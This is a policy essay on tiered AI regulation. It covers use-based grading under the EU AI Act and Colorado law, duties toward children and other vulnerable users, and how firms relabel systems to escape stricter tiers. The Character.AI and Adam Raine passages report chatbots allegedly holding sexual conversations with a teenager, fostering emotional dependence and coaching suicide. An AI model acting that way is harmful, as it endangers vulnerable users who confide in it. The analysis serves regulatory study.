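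Grading by use works only if someone notices when a stricter grade applies. A manager who pastes two CVs into a chatbot and asks which is better may not realise that this use is regulated, and the firm's purchasing records will list only a subscription to a writing tool. On a strict reading of Article 25, the firm may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. A shop with six staff seems very unlikely to carry out a conformity assessment because of one question.

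Colorado's SB 26-189 handles this better. It exempts chat assistants that give the public information or recommendations, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and that their terms forbid such use. If an employer uses one to choose staff anyway, the exemption should no longer apply, because the employer intended that use. The employer then has a deployer's duties and is responsible for its own misuse, but it does not take on the developer's paperwork unless it supplies the system to others.

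CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI shifts much of the risk to deployment choices, and that rigid roles become "counterproductive" once a system is in use. It proposes keeping one firm mainly responsible before a system goes on sale and sharing accountability afterwards. Sharing makes sense for warnings and incident reports, since the deployer sees the failure and the developer can often fix it. It is riskier for duties such as human review, because each firm might assume the other is doing it.

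Lists of uses also go out of date. Two years after adopting the Act, the EU had to amend it to ban AI "nudification" apps. The Commission can add uses to Annex III on its own authority, but only within the eight existing areas, and adding a ninth would need new legislation. The EU and Colorado also differ on which decisions to cover. Colorado covers a landlord who uses AI to choose tenants. Annex III has no entry for private renting, so it would cover the landlord's software only if it did something else on the list, such as scoring applicants' credit.

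Both lists cover decisions about people better than they cover advice and actions. Neither would normally cover a chatbot that misidentifies a poisonous mushroom or an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy. Some American states have passed separate laws on chatbots for children, which suggests legislators have noticed part of this gap.

Finally, the firms that would bear the duties usually classify the systems themselves. In the EU, the provider decides whether its system is exempt. In Colorado, the deployer makes the first judgement about whether a score materially influenced its decision or was only a trivial factor. Firms can misclassify a system by mistake, and they also have an incentive to do it deliberately, because complying with the lighter tier costs almost nothing.

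These mistakes would do less damage if every deployer owed a general duty of care that rose with the possible harm, and the list determined only who must also register, test and keep logs. A European landlord whose software isn't covered by Annex III would still have to check that it wasn't rejecting tenants unfairly. Colorado's 2024 Act combined a duty of care with specific requirements, but applied both only to listed decisions.

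## Giving more care to the people most at risk

A twelve-year-old who asks a chatbot about crash diets is more likely to be harmed than an adult who asks the same thing, but tiers based on capability, reach or use would treat the two conversations alike. Ranking people by vulnerability, as the Highway Code does, would treat them differently. Unlike a driver, though, a firm that runs a chatbot usually can't see when it is dealing with a child.

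### Vulnerability that nobody can see

Drivers can't always see who is vulnerable. Rule H1 of *The Highway Code* ends with a reminder that people may have impaired sight, hearing or mobility and that "this may not be obvious". A driver can slow down on noticing a child at the kerb, but can't tell whether an adult there is deaf, and so has to drive in a way that would be safe if they were. AI law needs both sorts of care, for people who are visibly vulnerable and for people who might be. The hard part is deciding which protections should apply only once a firm has recognised that somebody is vulnerable.

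French road law avoids the question by applying its order of vulnerability after the accident. The Badinter law of 5 July 1985 governs compensation for crashes involving motor vehicles. It is still current enough that a Paris insurance law course devoted its annual conference to it (Brochu, 2026, *Compte rendu du colloque annuel du Master II Droit des assurances*).

Under the final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi tendant à l'amélioration de la situation des victimes d'accidents* (1985), a driver's own fault can reduce or remove their compensation. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers are compensated for bodily injury even if they were at fault, unless their fault was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident. That exception does not apply to those among them who are under 16, over 70, or officially recognised as at least 80% disabled. They are compensated "in all cases", unless they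 deliberately used the driver's vehicle to hurt themselves.

French courts interpret inexcusable fault strictly because the law exists to protect victims, according to a course from the legal education provider UNJF. Since 1987, the term has meant a deliberate and exceptionally serious fault that exposes someone to an obvious danger for no good reason. Looking the wrong way before crossing falls far short of that, so Rai, who lost her case in London, would very probably have recovered full damages in France. The special protection for the young and old matters only in extreme cases. For example, a fifteen-year-old who climbed a barrier and ran across a motorway would recover full damages, while a forty-year-old who did the same might get nothing.

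The Badinter law gives extra protection to vulnerable people only if they were not in charge of something dangerous. Drivers are therefore excluded, however young they are, and a fifteen-year-old hit while riding a moped has less protection than one hit while riding a bicycle. An AI law could do the same. A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot needs protection from it, but one who uses an image generator to make fake nudes of a classmate is closer to the moped rider, because they are in charge of something that can harm others.

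French drivers don't have to know a victim's age, because the victim can prove it afterwards with a birth certificate. A similar rule for AI would make a firm pay in full for a child's physical injury whether or not it knew the user was a child, and leave the firm to decide how to prevent the injury. But compensation is a poor remedy for a death. French victims can also rely on compulsory insurance, and on a guarantee fund if the driver is uninsured or never found, whereas AI has no such fund.

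### The Character.AI cases

StateScoop recounts that Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, took his own life in 2024 after forming an emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that let people talk to invented or imitated characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to seem human and keep children talking, that they had held sexual conversations with her son, and that the service had not responded properly when he mentioned suicide. In a Texas case, another family alleged that after their autistic seventeen-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

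In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims continue. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Character.AI had been careless or what it should have known about the people using its service.

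The company had already changed its service by then. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, and later gave parents reports on how long their children spent on the service. In November 2025, it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and began estimating users' ages to enforce the change.

### What a firm has to know about its users

Legislators have answered the question the settlements left open in several ways. The table includes guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks and insurers, because it covers many more kinds of vulnerability than the American chatbot laws.

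| Rule | People it protects | What the firm must know | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable through age, disability or their social or economic situation | No knowledge of the individual required | Not exploit the vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| California SB 243 | Minors | That this user is a minor | Say that the chatbot is AI, suggest breaks, take steps against sexual content |
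| California SB 1119 | Minors | Every user's age, unless it protects everyone as a minor | Limit time, alert parents to threats of self-harm, keep a safety plan |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Minors | An estimate of age, with extra duties once it knows | Offer no rewards for engagement, act against sexual content and emotional dependence |
| FCA guidance | Anyone whose circumstances make them easily harmed | Its customers' likely needs, and signs that a customer is struggling | Adapt products, service and staff training |

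The EU ban has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that exploit a vulnerability with the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so a firm can't escape it by showing that it meant no harm. A clear case would be a chatbot that learns that a pensioner is lonely and uses this to talk her out of her savings. But the ban only forbids exploitation. A chatbot that carelessly gives a child dangerous diet advice probably isn't exploiting a vulnerability, and the ban doesn't require firms to take special care to prevent such mistakes.

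California's first law, the state Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires an operator to remind a user it "knows is a minor" at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For users of any age, the operator must have a protocol for suicidal conversations that includes referring people to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

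The word "knows" gave firms a reason not to ask users their age, because a service that never asked would know of few minors and so owe duties to few. California abandoned this approach within a year. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, deletes the duties that depended on knowing that a user was a minor, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

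The law takes its popular name from Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents accuse ChatGPT of coaching him. OpenAI supported the law, even though companies could be liable for failing to act on a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Colorado chose a middle course. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) will require operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The extra duties begin when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but the state's draft rules make it hard to avoid them by ignoring evidence of age. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence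 Service Rules* list signs that an operator has wilfully disregarded a user's age, which include ignoring a parent's complaint, ignoring repeated talk of high school, and pre-filling the sign-up form with an adult birth date. An inconclusive age check doesn't entitle the operator to assume that the user is an adult.

The draft is also unusually specific about emotional dependence. Regulators would consider whether the operator had tested its chatbot for telling a child to keep their conversations secret, claiming to understand the child better than anyone else, or expressing loneliness or guilt to stop the child leaving. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) similarly lists isolation from "real-world supports" among the harms that operators must act against. The draft calls for reasonable measures against emotional dependence, but for whatever is technically feasible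 against sexual content. Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group, reads the second test as leaving out cost altogether. The draft also mentions not deploying the chatbot as an alternative if no safeguard works. This departs from Learned Hand's formula, under which a precaution can always be too expensive.

These rules may still change. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger ones in late October 2026, when the department held a public hearing.

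### How many users are in crisis or dependent

OpenAI published the largest figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

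These numbers come from OpenAI's own software, and the company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The numbers also aren't evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service this large will have many users in crisis. Whether ChatGPT caused their distress matters less for a duty of care than for blame, because a firm that can foresee 1.2 million such conversations a week has to prepare for them.

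In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported the results of using software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Roughly one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, and one in 1,200 involved a severe attachment to the chatbot. These rates are shares of conversations, not people, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude, which suggests that a law protecting only minors would miss many vulnerable people.

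The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a four-week trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with it. StateScoop reports that people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

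A survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, published in JAMA Network Open in November 2025, found that 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 93% said it had helped. Healthier Colorado cites research in the same journal as finding that more than 40% of young people who sought such advice from chatbots were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. Someone who is nervous about an exam doesn't need a hotline, so this may be less serious than it sounds, but the figure is high if many of them were in danger.

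When few users are at risk, most alerts can be false even if the software is accurate. Suppose a firm screens a million users, of whom 1,500 are planning suicide, and its software catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about one alert in eight is right. Showing a hotline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but alerting a parent could do a great deal, particularly if the teenager is afraid of that parent. A firm should therefore have stronger evidence before it takes an action that could do more harm. Colorado's draft partly reflects this principle, since operators would report how many of their crisis referrals involved a real risk and describe the safeguards that apply before they contact anyone else.

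### Finding out who is a child

Age estimation has a similar problem. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1 million of them minors, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and 90% of the adults. It will miss 100,000 minors and misclassify 900,000 adults, so half the users it classifies as minors will be adults. Colorado's draft would require operators to report both kinds of mistake.

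Better age estimates usually require collecting or examining more private information. A firm can ask for a passport, scan a face, or search conversations for talk of homework. People who confide in a chatbot about an illness have good reason not to want their passport attached to the conversation. Under the Colorado draft, operators should collect only what they need to check age, delete it as soon as they can, and offer alternatives to official identification. They may also accept cryptographic proofs that show only whether someone is a minor. But they are still expected to revise their estimates using what people say and how they behave, so the monitoring continues after the check.

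Another method, from California, keeps most of this away from the chatbot. Under AB 1043, which takes effect in 2027, a parent enters a child's age when setting up a device, and apps receive only one of four age bands. Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores* notes that nobody has to upload photo identification. This is cheap and fairly private, but it fails when a child borrows a parent's tablet or sets up the device alone. Colorado's draft would have operators use such signals but not ignore reliable evidence that they are wrong.

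A single cutoff at 18 is also crude, because a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old need different protections. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119 describes yearly risk assessments that compare age groups and stages of development. Colorado's law requires parental controls on chatbots that children under 13 can use, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Narrower age bands fit protections to children more closely, but they require more exact age estimates.

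### People who are vulnerable for a while

An adult whose wife died last week may be in more danger from a chatbot than a sensible sixteen-year-old, though he isn't on any list of vulnerable groups and may be fine in a year. The FCA's 2021 guidance accounts for such cases by looking at circumstances instead of groups. It names health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and limited capability, such as poor literacy. Firms should understand what their customers are likely to need, train staff to notice signs of difficulty, and make it easy for people to say they need help, but they don't have to diagnose anyone. Like the advisory parts of the Highway Code, the guidance isn't itself binding, but it informs how the regulator applies binding rules.

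By the FCA's definition, about half of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in 2024. That group is too large to be useful as a tier with its own paperwork, which is a good reason to design the ordinary service for people who are tired, grieving or bad with numbers.

A chatbot also has an advantage over a driver because it deals with the same person for hours or months and can respond to what they reveal. Colorado's draft counts exchanges across several threads as one continuous interaction and treats recurring signs of suicidal thinking as serious, even if no single message is alarming. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which dependent users are the most likely to have.

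### When protection shuts people out

Unlike a driver, who can't remove children from the pavement, a firm can close children's accounts. The more it owes vulnerable users, the more reason it has to exclude them. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors shows that this can happen. That decision may have been right for a service built around emotional role-play, but it would be a loss if homework tutors did the same, or if a bank steered disabled customers away from its chatbot to avoid a higher duty.

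Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064 for this reason in October 2025. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. According to DLA Piper (2025), he objected that this might amount to a ban on children's use. Child advocates had preferred the bill to SB 243 (CalMatters, 2025), but Newsom had a point, because almost any language model is foreseeably capable of producing something harmful. SB 1119 instead specifies safeguards for chatbots that children continue to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about a social media law that Newsom signed the same day. According to Lecher, the group believes the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences".

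Safe defaults for everyone solve much of this problem. If a chatbot never pretends to be human, never begs anyone to stay and always offers help to a suicidal user, the firm can protect people without first working out who is fifteen or recently bereaved. The Code takes this approach at junctions, where drivers should give way to every waiting pedestrian, not only frail ones. Defaults are also cheaper to run than age checks, which matters to small firms. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119 records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill imposes disproportionate costs on start-ups.

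Adults would reasonably object if every protection for children became a default. A novelist may want a chatbot to write a sex scene, and a housebound man may not want a time limit on the only conversation he has that day. A drafter should give everyone the protections that inconvenience adults little, and reserve the restrictive ones for users the firm has reason to think are minors. When a user's age is in doubt, the firm can start with the restrictions and let adults lift them through a quick, private age check. OpenAI has worked roughly this way since January 2026, when ChatGPT began applying its under-18 settings to users whose age it could not confidently estimate.

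Some protections can't be set by default. Under Colorado's draft, a chatbot's memory can be off by default for every minor, but an operator can't alert a parent without knowing which user is a child and who the parent is.

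## How systems are relabelled to escape a higher tier

Whatever measure a law uses to grade AI systems, firms often classify their own systems and save money if those systems fall in a lower tier. Drafters can therefore expect some firms to label systems in ways that avoid a higher tier, and can estimate how strong the temptation will be.

### When relabelling pays

Suppose that complying with the higher tier costs a firm S, that the fine for pretending to belong in the lighter one is F, and that the regulator has a chance p of catching the pretence. A firm that cares only about money will relabel its system if

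S > p × F.

If compliance costs a firm £2 million and the fine is £10 million, relabelling saves money on average when the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10%, the expected fine is £1 million, which is £1 million less than the cost of compliance.

Real firms also worry about their reputations, and many managers obey the law because it is the law. But the calculation can understate the temptation too. If the £2 million is a yearly cost and the regulator needs three years to finish a case, the firm has saved £6 million before it pays anything, so relabelling is profitable as long as the chance of detection is below 60%. And if the boundary between tiers is vague, a firm that the regulator catches can say it read the rule differently, and may only have to start complying.

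A steep step between tiers makes this worse. If the whole £2 million falls due at a single line, a firm just above the line can avoid all of it with a small lie, which is the hardest kind to detect. If the law instead spread the cost over ten steps of £200,000, the same lie would save only £200,000, and a 2% chance of a £10 million fine would be enough to deter it. To save the full £2 million, the firm would have to place its system ten steps too low, and somebody would probably notice.

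### French firms with 49 employees

France has a well-studied step of this kind at 50 employees, where a firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed information about its staff to the labour ministry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France there was a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. The paper estimates from the shape of the bulge and the shortage of larger firms that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the economy lost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

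These estimates assume that firms reporting 49 employees really had 49. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff numbers firms declared in their tax returns with a count rebuilt from payroll records. The spike at 49 appeared in the 2006 tax returns but not in the payroll records.

Many firms of every size misstated their staff numbers on the tax return, but the share declaring too few jumped from about 50% to about 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting. A wrong figure on the tax return brought no penalty, whereas a wrong payroll declaration could bring a heavy fine. The tax figure was also usually the only public one, so a union looking for firms that ought to have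 a works council had to rely largely on it. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, which suggests that under-declaring helped firms avoid having one.

Some firms that seemed to be refusing to grow were therefore misreporting their size, and the estimates of economic damage may be too high because many firms above the line were not carrying out their duties. An AI threshold would raise the same doubt. If a dozen chatbot services each reported 44 million users in the EU, just under the Digital Services Act's line, a regulator should check how they counted before concluding that the law had stopped them growing.

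### Trucks, e-bikes and self-driving cars

American fuel-economy law sets easier targets for light trucks than for cars. Standards set in 2024, and since revised, required light trucks to average 45 miles per gallon by 2031, according to SEMA News, and cars about 65. The truck class includes minivans and larger SUVs as well as pickups. A vehicle can qualify as a truck through its off-road ability, for which it currently has to meet four of five measurements, such as ground clearance and the angle of slope it can approach (S&P Global lists all five). Subaru raised its 2005 Outback slightly so that even the saloon version would count as a truck.

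Subaru made a real change to the Outback, but it did nothing for fuel economy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acknowledged the general problem in December 2025, when it proposed classifying vehicles by their "attributes and capabilities" from model year 2028. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) predicted that its changes together would give manufacturers less reason to add features that buyers don't want and that save little fuel. The proposal would have moved minivans, and probably most three-row SUVs built like cars, out of the truck class unless they qualified for it in another way.

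In the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), carmakers asked for changes to the new definitions and for more time. *Final CAFE redo coming soon* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the final fuel-economy rule cleared White House review in August. The rule's new deadlines start on 30 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA resets fuel economy rules while preparing future fuel targets*. The classes matter less for now because in 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the standards to zero.

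The e-bike label can be false. In Britain, an electric bicycle counts as a pedal cycle if it has pedals, its motor has a continuous rating of no more than 250 watts, and the motor stops helping at 15.5 mph. Anything faster or more powerful is generally a moped or motorcycle, so the rider needs a licence, registration and insurance. Some sellers market much more powerful machines as e-bikes, or fit a speed limit that the buyer can switch off in an app. Doubling the speed from 15.5 to 31 mph quadruples the machine's kinetic energy. An AI vendor could similarly ship a tool with its ranking feature turned off, describe it to the regulator in that state, and let customers turn the feature on in the settings menu.

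Tesla labelled its system differently for its regulator and its customers. In 2020 it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the system was driver assistance, which a driver has to supervise constantly. This kept the cars outside the state's permit and reporting rules for autonomous vehicles. But from May 2021, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

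The California DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over names including "Autopilot". Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. Two years after the filing, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The judge wrote that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" as a name "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla dropped the misleading marketing and kept its licence, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*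 (2026).

Tesla accurately told the regulator that its cars needed supervision. The false label was the one customers saw, and the case was about misleading advertising, not about the cars being in the wrong legal class. Still, it shows why it is useful to compare what a company tells regulators with what it tells customers. If a vendor tells an authority that its software does a "narrow procedural task" and tells employers that it finds the best candidate, at least one of those descriptions needs explaining. The deterrent can also be weak. Tesla did not lose a day of sales to the suspension, and the outcome came nearly five years after the first advertisements.

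### New York City's hiring law

The best AI evidence of relabelling comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city has had to have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit measures whether the tool treats people differently by sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, its impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

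The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says a tool meets this test in three cases: when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's decision. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of the third case, in which staff choose ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

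Under this definition, two employers can use identical software and only one needs an audit. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains that employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can "properly note that they are not covered".

A manager's score can carry most of the weight on paper but have little effect in practice. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the manager's score 60%, which puts the tool outside the law. The software scores applicants anywhere from 0 to 100, but the manager gives everyone between 70 and 75. Ana gets 90 from the software and 70 from the manager, for a total of 78. Ben gets 50 and 75, for a total of 65. The manager's marks can add at most 3 points to the difference between two applicants' totals, so whenever the software's scores differ by 8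 points or more, the applicant it scored higher ranks first. The software therefore determines nearly every decision, even though the employer has described its procedure truthfully.

### What the silence of employers means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students did this in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

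The 373 employers with no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some might not have used such a tool at all, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs fell outside the definition. Others might still have been looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published audits, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers. The compliance rate would be 70% if only 20 did, and 7% if 200 did.

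When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 were surely right. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, and others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to escape the law.

A larger search in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. Such software does not necessarily score applicants, so the gap between the two figures does not measure evasion either.

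There is better evidence that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors of these tools said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish the audit. One employer in New York had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

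An employer with a low ratio has a strong reason to stay silent. Suppose that publishing the ratio adds a 10% chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case, an expected cost of $1 million. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a year, so silence is cheaper even if the city is certain to catch the employer. The real maximum may be higher, because the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. In this example, the price of the audit hardly matters compared with the risk of a lawsuit.

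New York employers were in any case unlikely to face a fine. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

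If a regulator really caught one breach in 17, a £10 million fine would deter only firms that stood to save less than about £590,000. But the comptroller's 17 were potential breaches, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that all 32 companies were already known to have published audits. The comparison therefore shows how well DCWP checked these firms, not how many others had relabelled their tools. Relabelling is harder to detect because there is no document to check.

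DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its commissioner had told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new money for this work and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test complaints are misdirected. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding evasion that did not depend on complaints.

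### Six ways into a lighter tier

Some firms can escape a higher tier just by describing their product differently. The simplest claim is that a tool is advisory, as with the New York employers who said they didn't rely on it "solely". Another is that the product has a narrow and harmless purpose. Before Britain banned mephedrone in 2010, shops labelled the drug "plant food" and "not for human consumption" to avoid the law on medicines. AI vendors can make the same kind of claim under the EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, unless their system profiles people.

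Firms can also relabel a product by describing it as entertainment or a general assistant. Microsoft's 2023 terms for its Bing chatbot described the service as "for entertainment purposes only", while the company promoted it as a new way to search the web. That wording helped to limit Microsoft's liability, but there was no tier for companion chatbots to escape at the time. California created one with its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which excludes bots that firms use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. A developer could use the label "personal productivity assistant" to sell a chatbot that remembers a lonely user's day and says it missed him. The label should not exempt the bot, because the law's test is whether a bot is capable of meeting someone's social needs, but a regulator would have to talk to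 the bot to find out.

Adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends costs more but convinces outsiders more easily. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A doctor's signature on each refusal would have satisfied anyone checking whether a human had made the decision, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

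A firm can also divide itself, its audience or its product. Some French employers split one business into several companies, each too small to need a works council. In the 1970s the courts responded by treating closely linked companies as a single "economic and social unit". An online service can argue that only some of its visitors should be counted, as Zalando did in court, though it did so openly and on the basis of a real distinction. A vendor of hiring software could sell the part that scores applicants and the part that sorts the list as separate products, and claim that neither ranks anybody.

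A company can stay just below a threshold without deceiving anyone. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 and its computing power unchanged. Nvidia openly complied with the rule as written, but the chip was still very useful for training AI, which the rule was meant to prevent. The American government rewrote the rule a year later. A developer that ended a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American states' threshold, would be in the same position as Nvidia.

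### Evasion, honest classification and real redesign

None of these methods proves bad faith by itself. Some tools really are advisory, some reviewers do read the file, and some companies split for reasons unrelated to regulation. The best way to identify evasion is to compare the system's effects on people before and after the change.

Suppose three vendors each tell a regulator that their hiring software belongs in the lighter tier. Alder's software used to show a list headed "ranking" and now shows the same list in the same order under the heading "match insights", so Alder is evading the law. Birch has deleted the scores and shows applicants alphabetically, so managers have to read the applications. This makes the product less powerful and less dangerous, which is what the higher tier was supposed to encourage, and regulators should welcome the change even if Birch's only motive was to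 save money. Cedar's software has only ever copied dates and job titles into a table, so Cedar has classified it honestly and its lighter duties are justified.

The raised Outback and the slower Nvidia chip fit none of these descriptions, because their makers changed the product and told the truth about it. But the harm the rule was meant to reduce hardly fell. A regulator can't fairly punish a firm for meeting the definition it was given. When many firms redesign in this way, the definition is measuring the wrong thing.

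Some employers in New York have changed what they do. One in the study by Wright and colleagues said that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is harder to say whether applicants are better off, since hurried managers now screen more of them in place of biased algorithms, and no law requires anyone to audit the managers' decisions. One commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) complained that a human typically scans a CV for ten seconds and goes with a gut feeling. In the same comments, the hospital group NYU Langone Health said that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and could not process them without data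 analytics. It openly asked the city to consider exempting health care, so officials could examine the request and refuse it.

Firms also have less incentive to cheat when they can redesign a system to make it safer. The firm facing £2 million of compliance costs and a £10 million fine might be able to make its system safe enough for the lighter tier for £500,000, including lost sales. Relabelling would then be the cheapest choice only if the chance of detection were below 5%, instead of 20%. A regulator that could never catch one cheat in five might still catch one in twenty. But the incentive to redesign depends on the lighter tier accepting redesigned systems. If the law kept Birch in the higher tier because its product was still called hiring software, Birch would have spent the £500,000 for nothing, and next time it might copy Alder.

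## Writing tiers that depend on function and not on labels

Firms gain nothing by relabelling a system if its tier depends on what it does to people. Drafters have to combine several clauses to achieve this, and each one blocks some kinds of evasion but places some burden on honest firms. Colorado spent the second half of 2026 on the hardest part, deciding when software has influenced a decision that a person signed.

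### A minimum duty for everyone

If every deployer owes reasonable care whatever its tier, moving down a tier saves less. Suppose, as before, that the higher tier costs a firm £2 million and the fine for relabelling is £10 million. If ordinary care would require £1.2 million of the same testing and staff anyway, relabelling saves only £800,000. Relabelling then pays only if the chance of detection is below 8%, instead of 20%. This assumes the firm also expects somebody to enforce the minimum duty, and enforcement is easier if injured people can sue.

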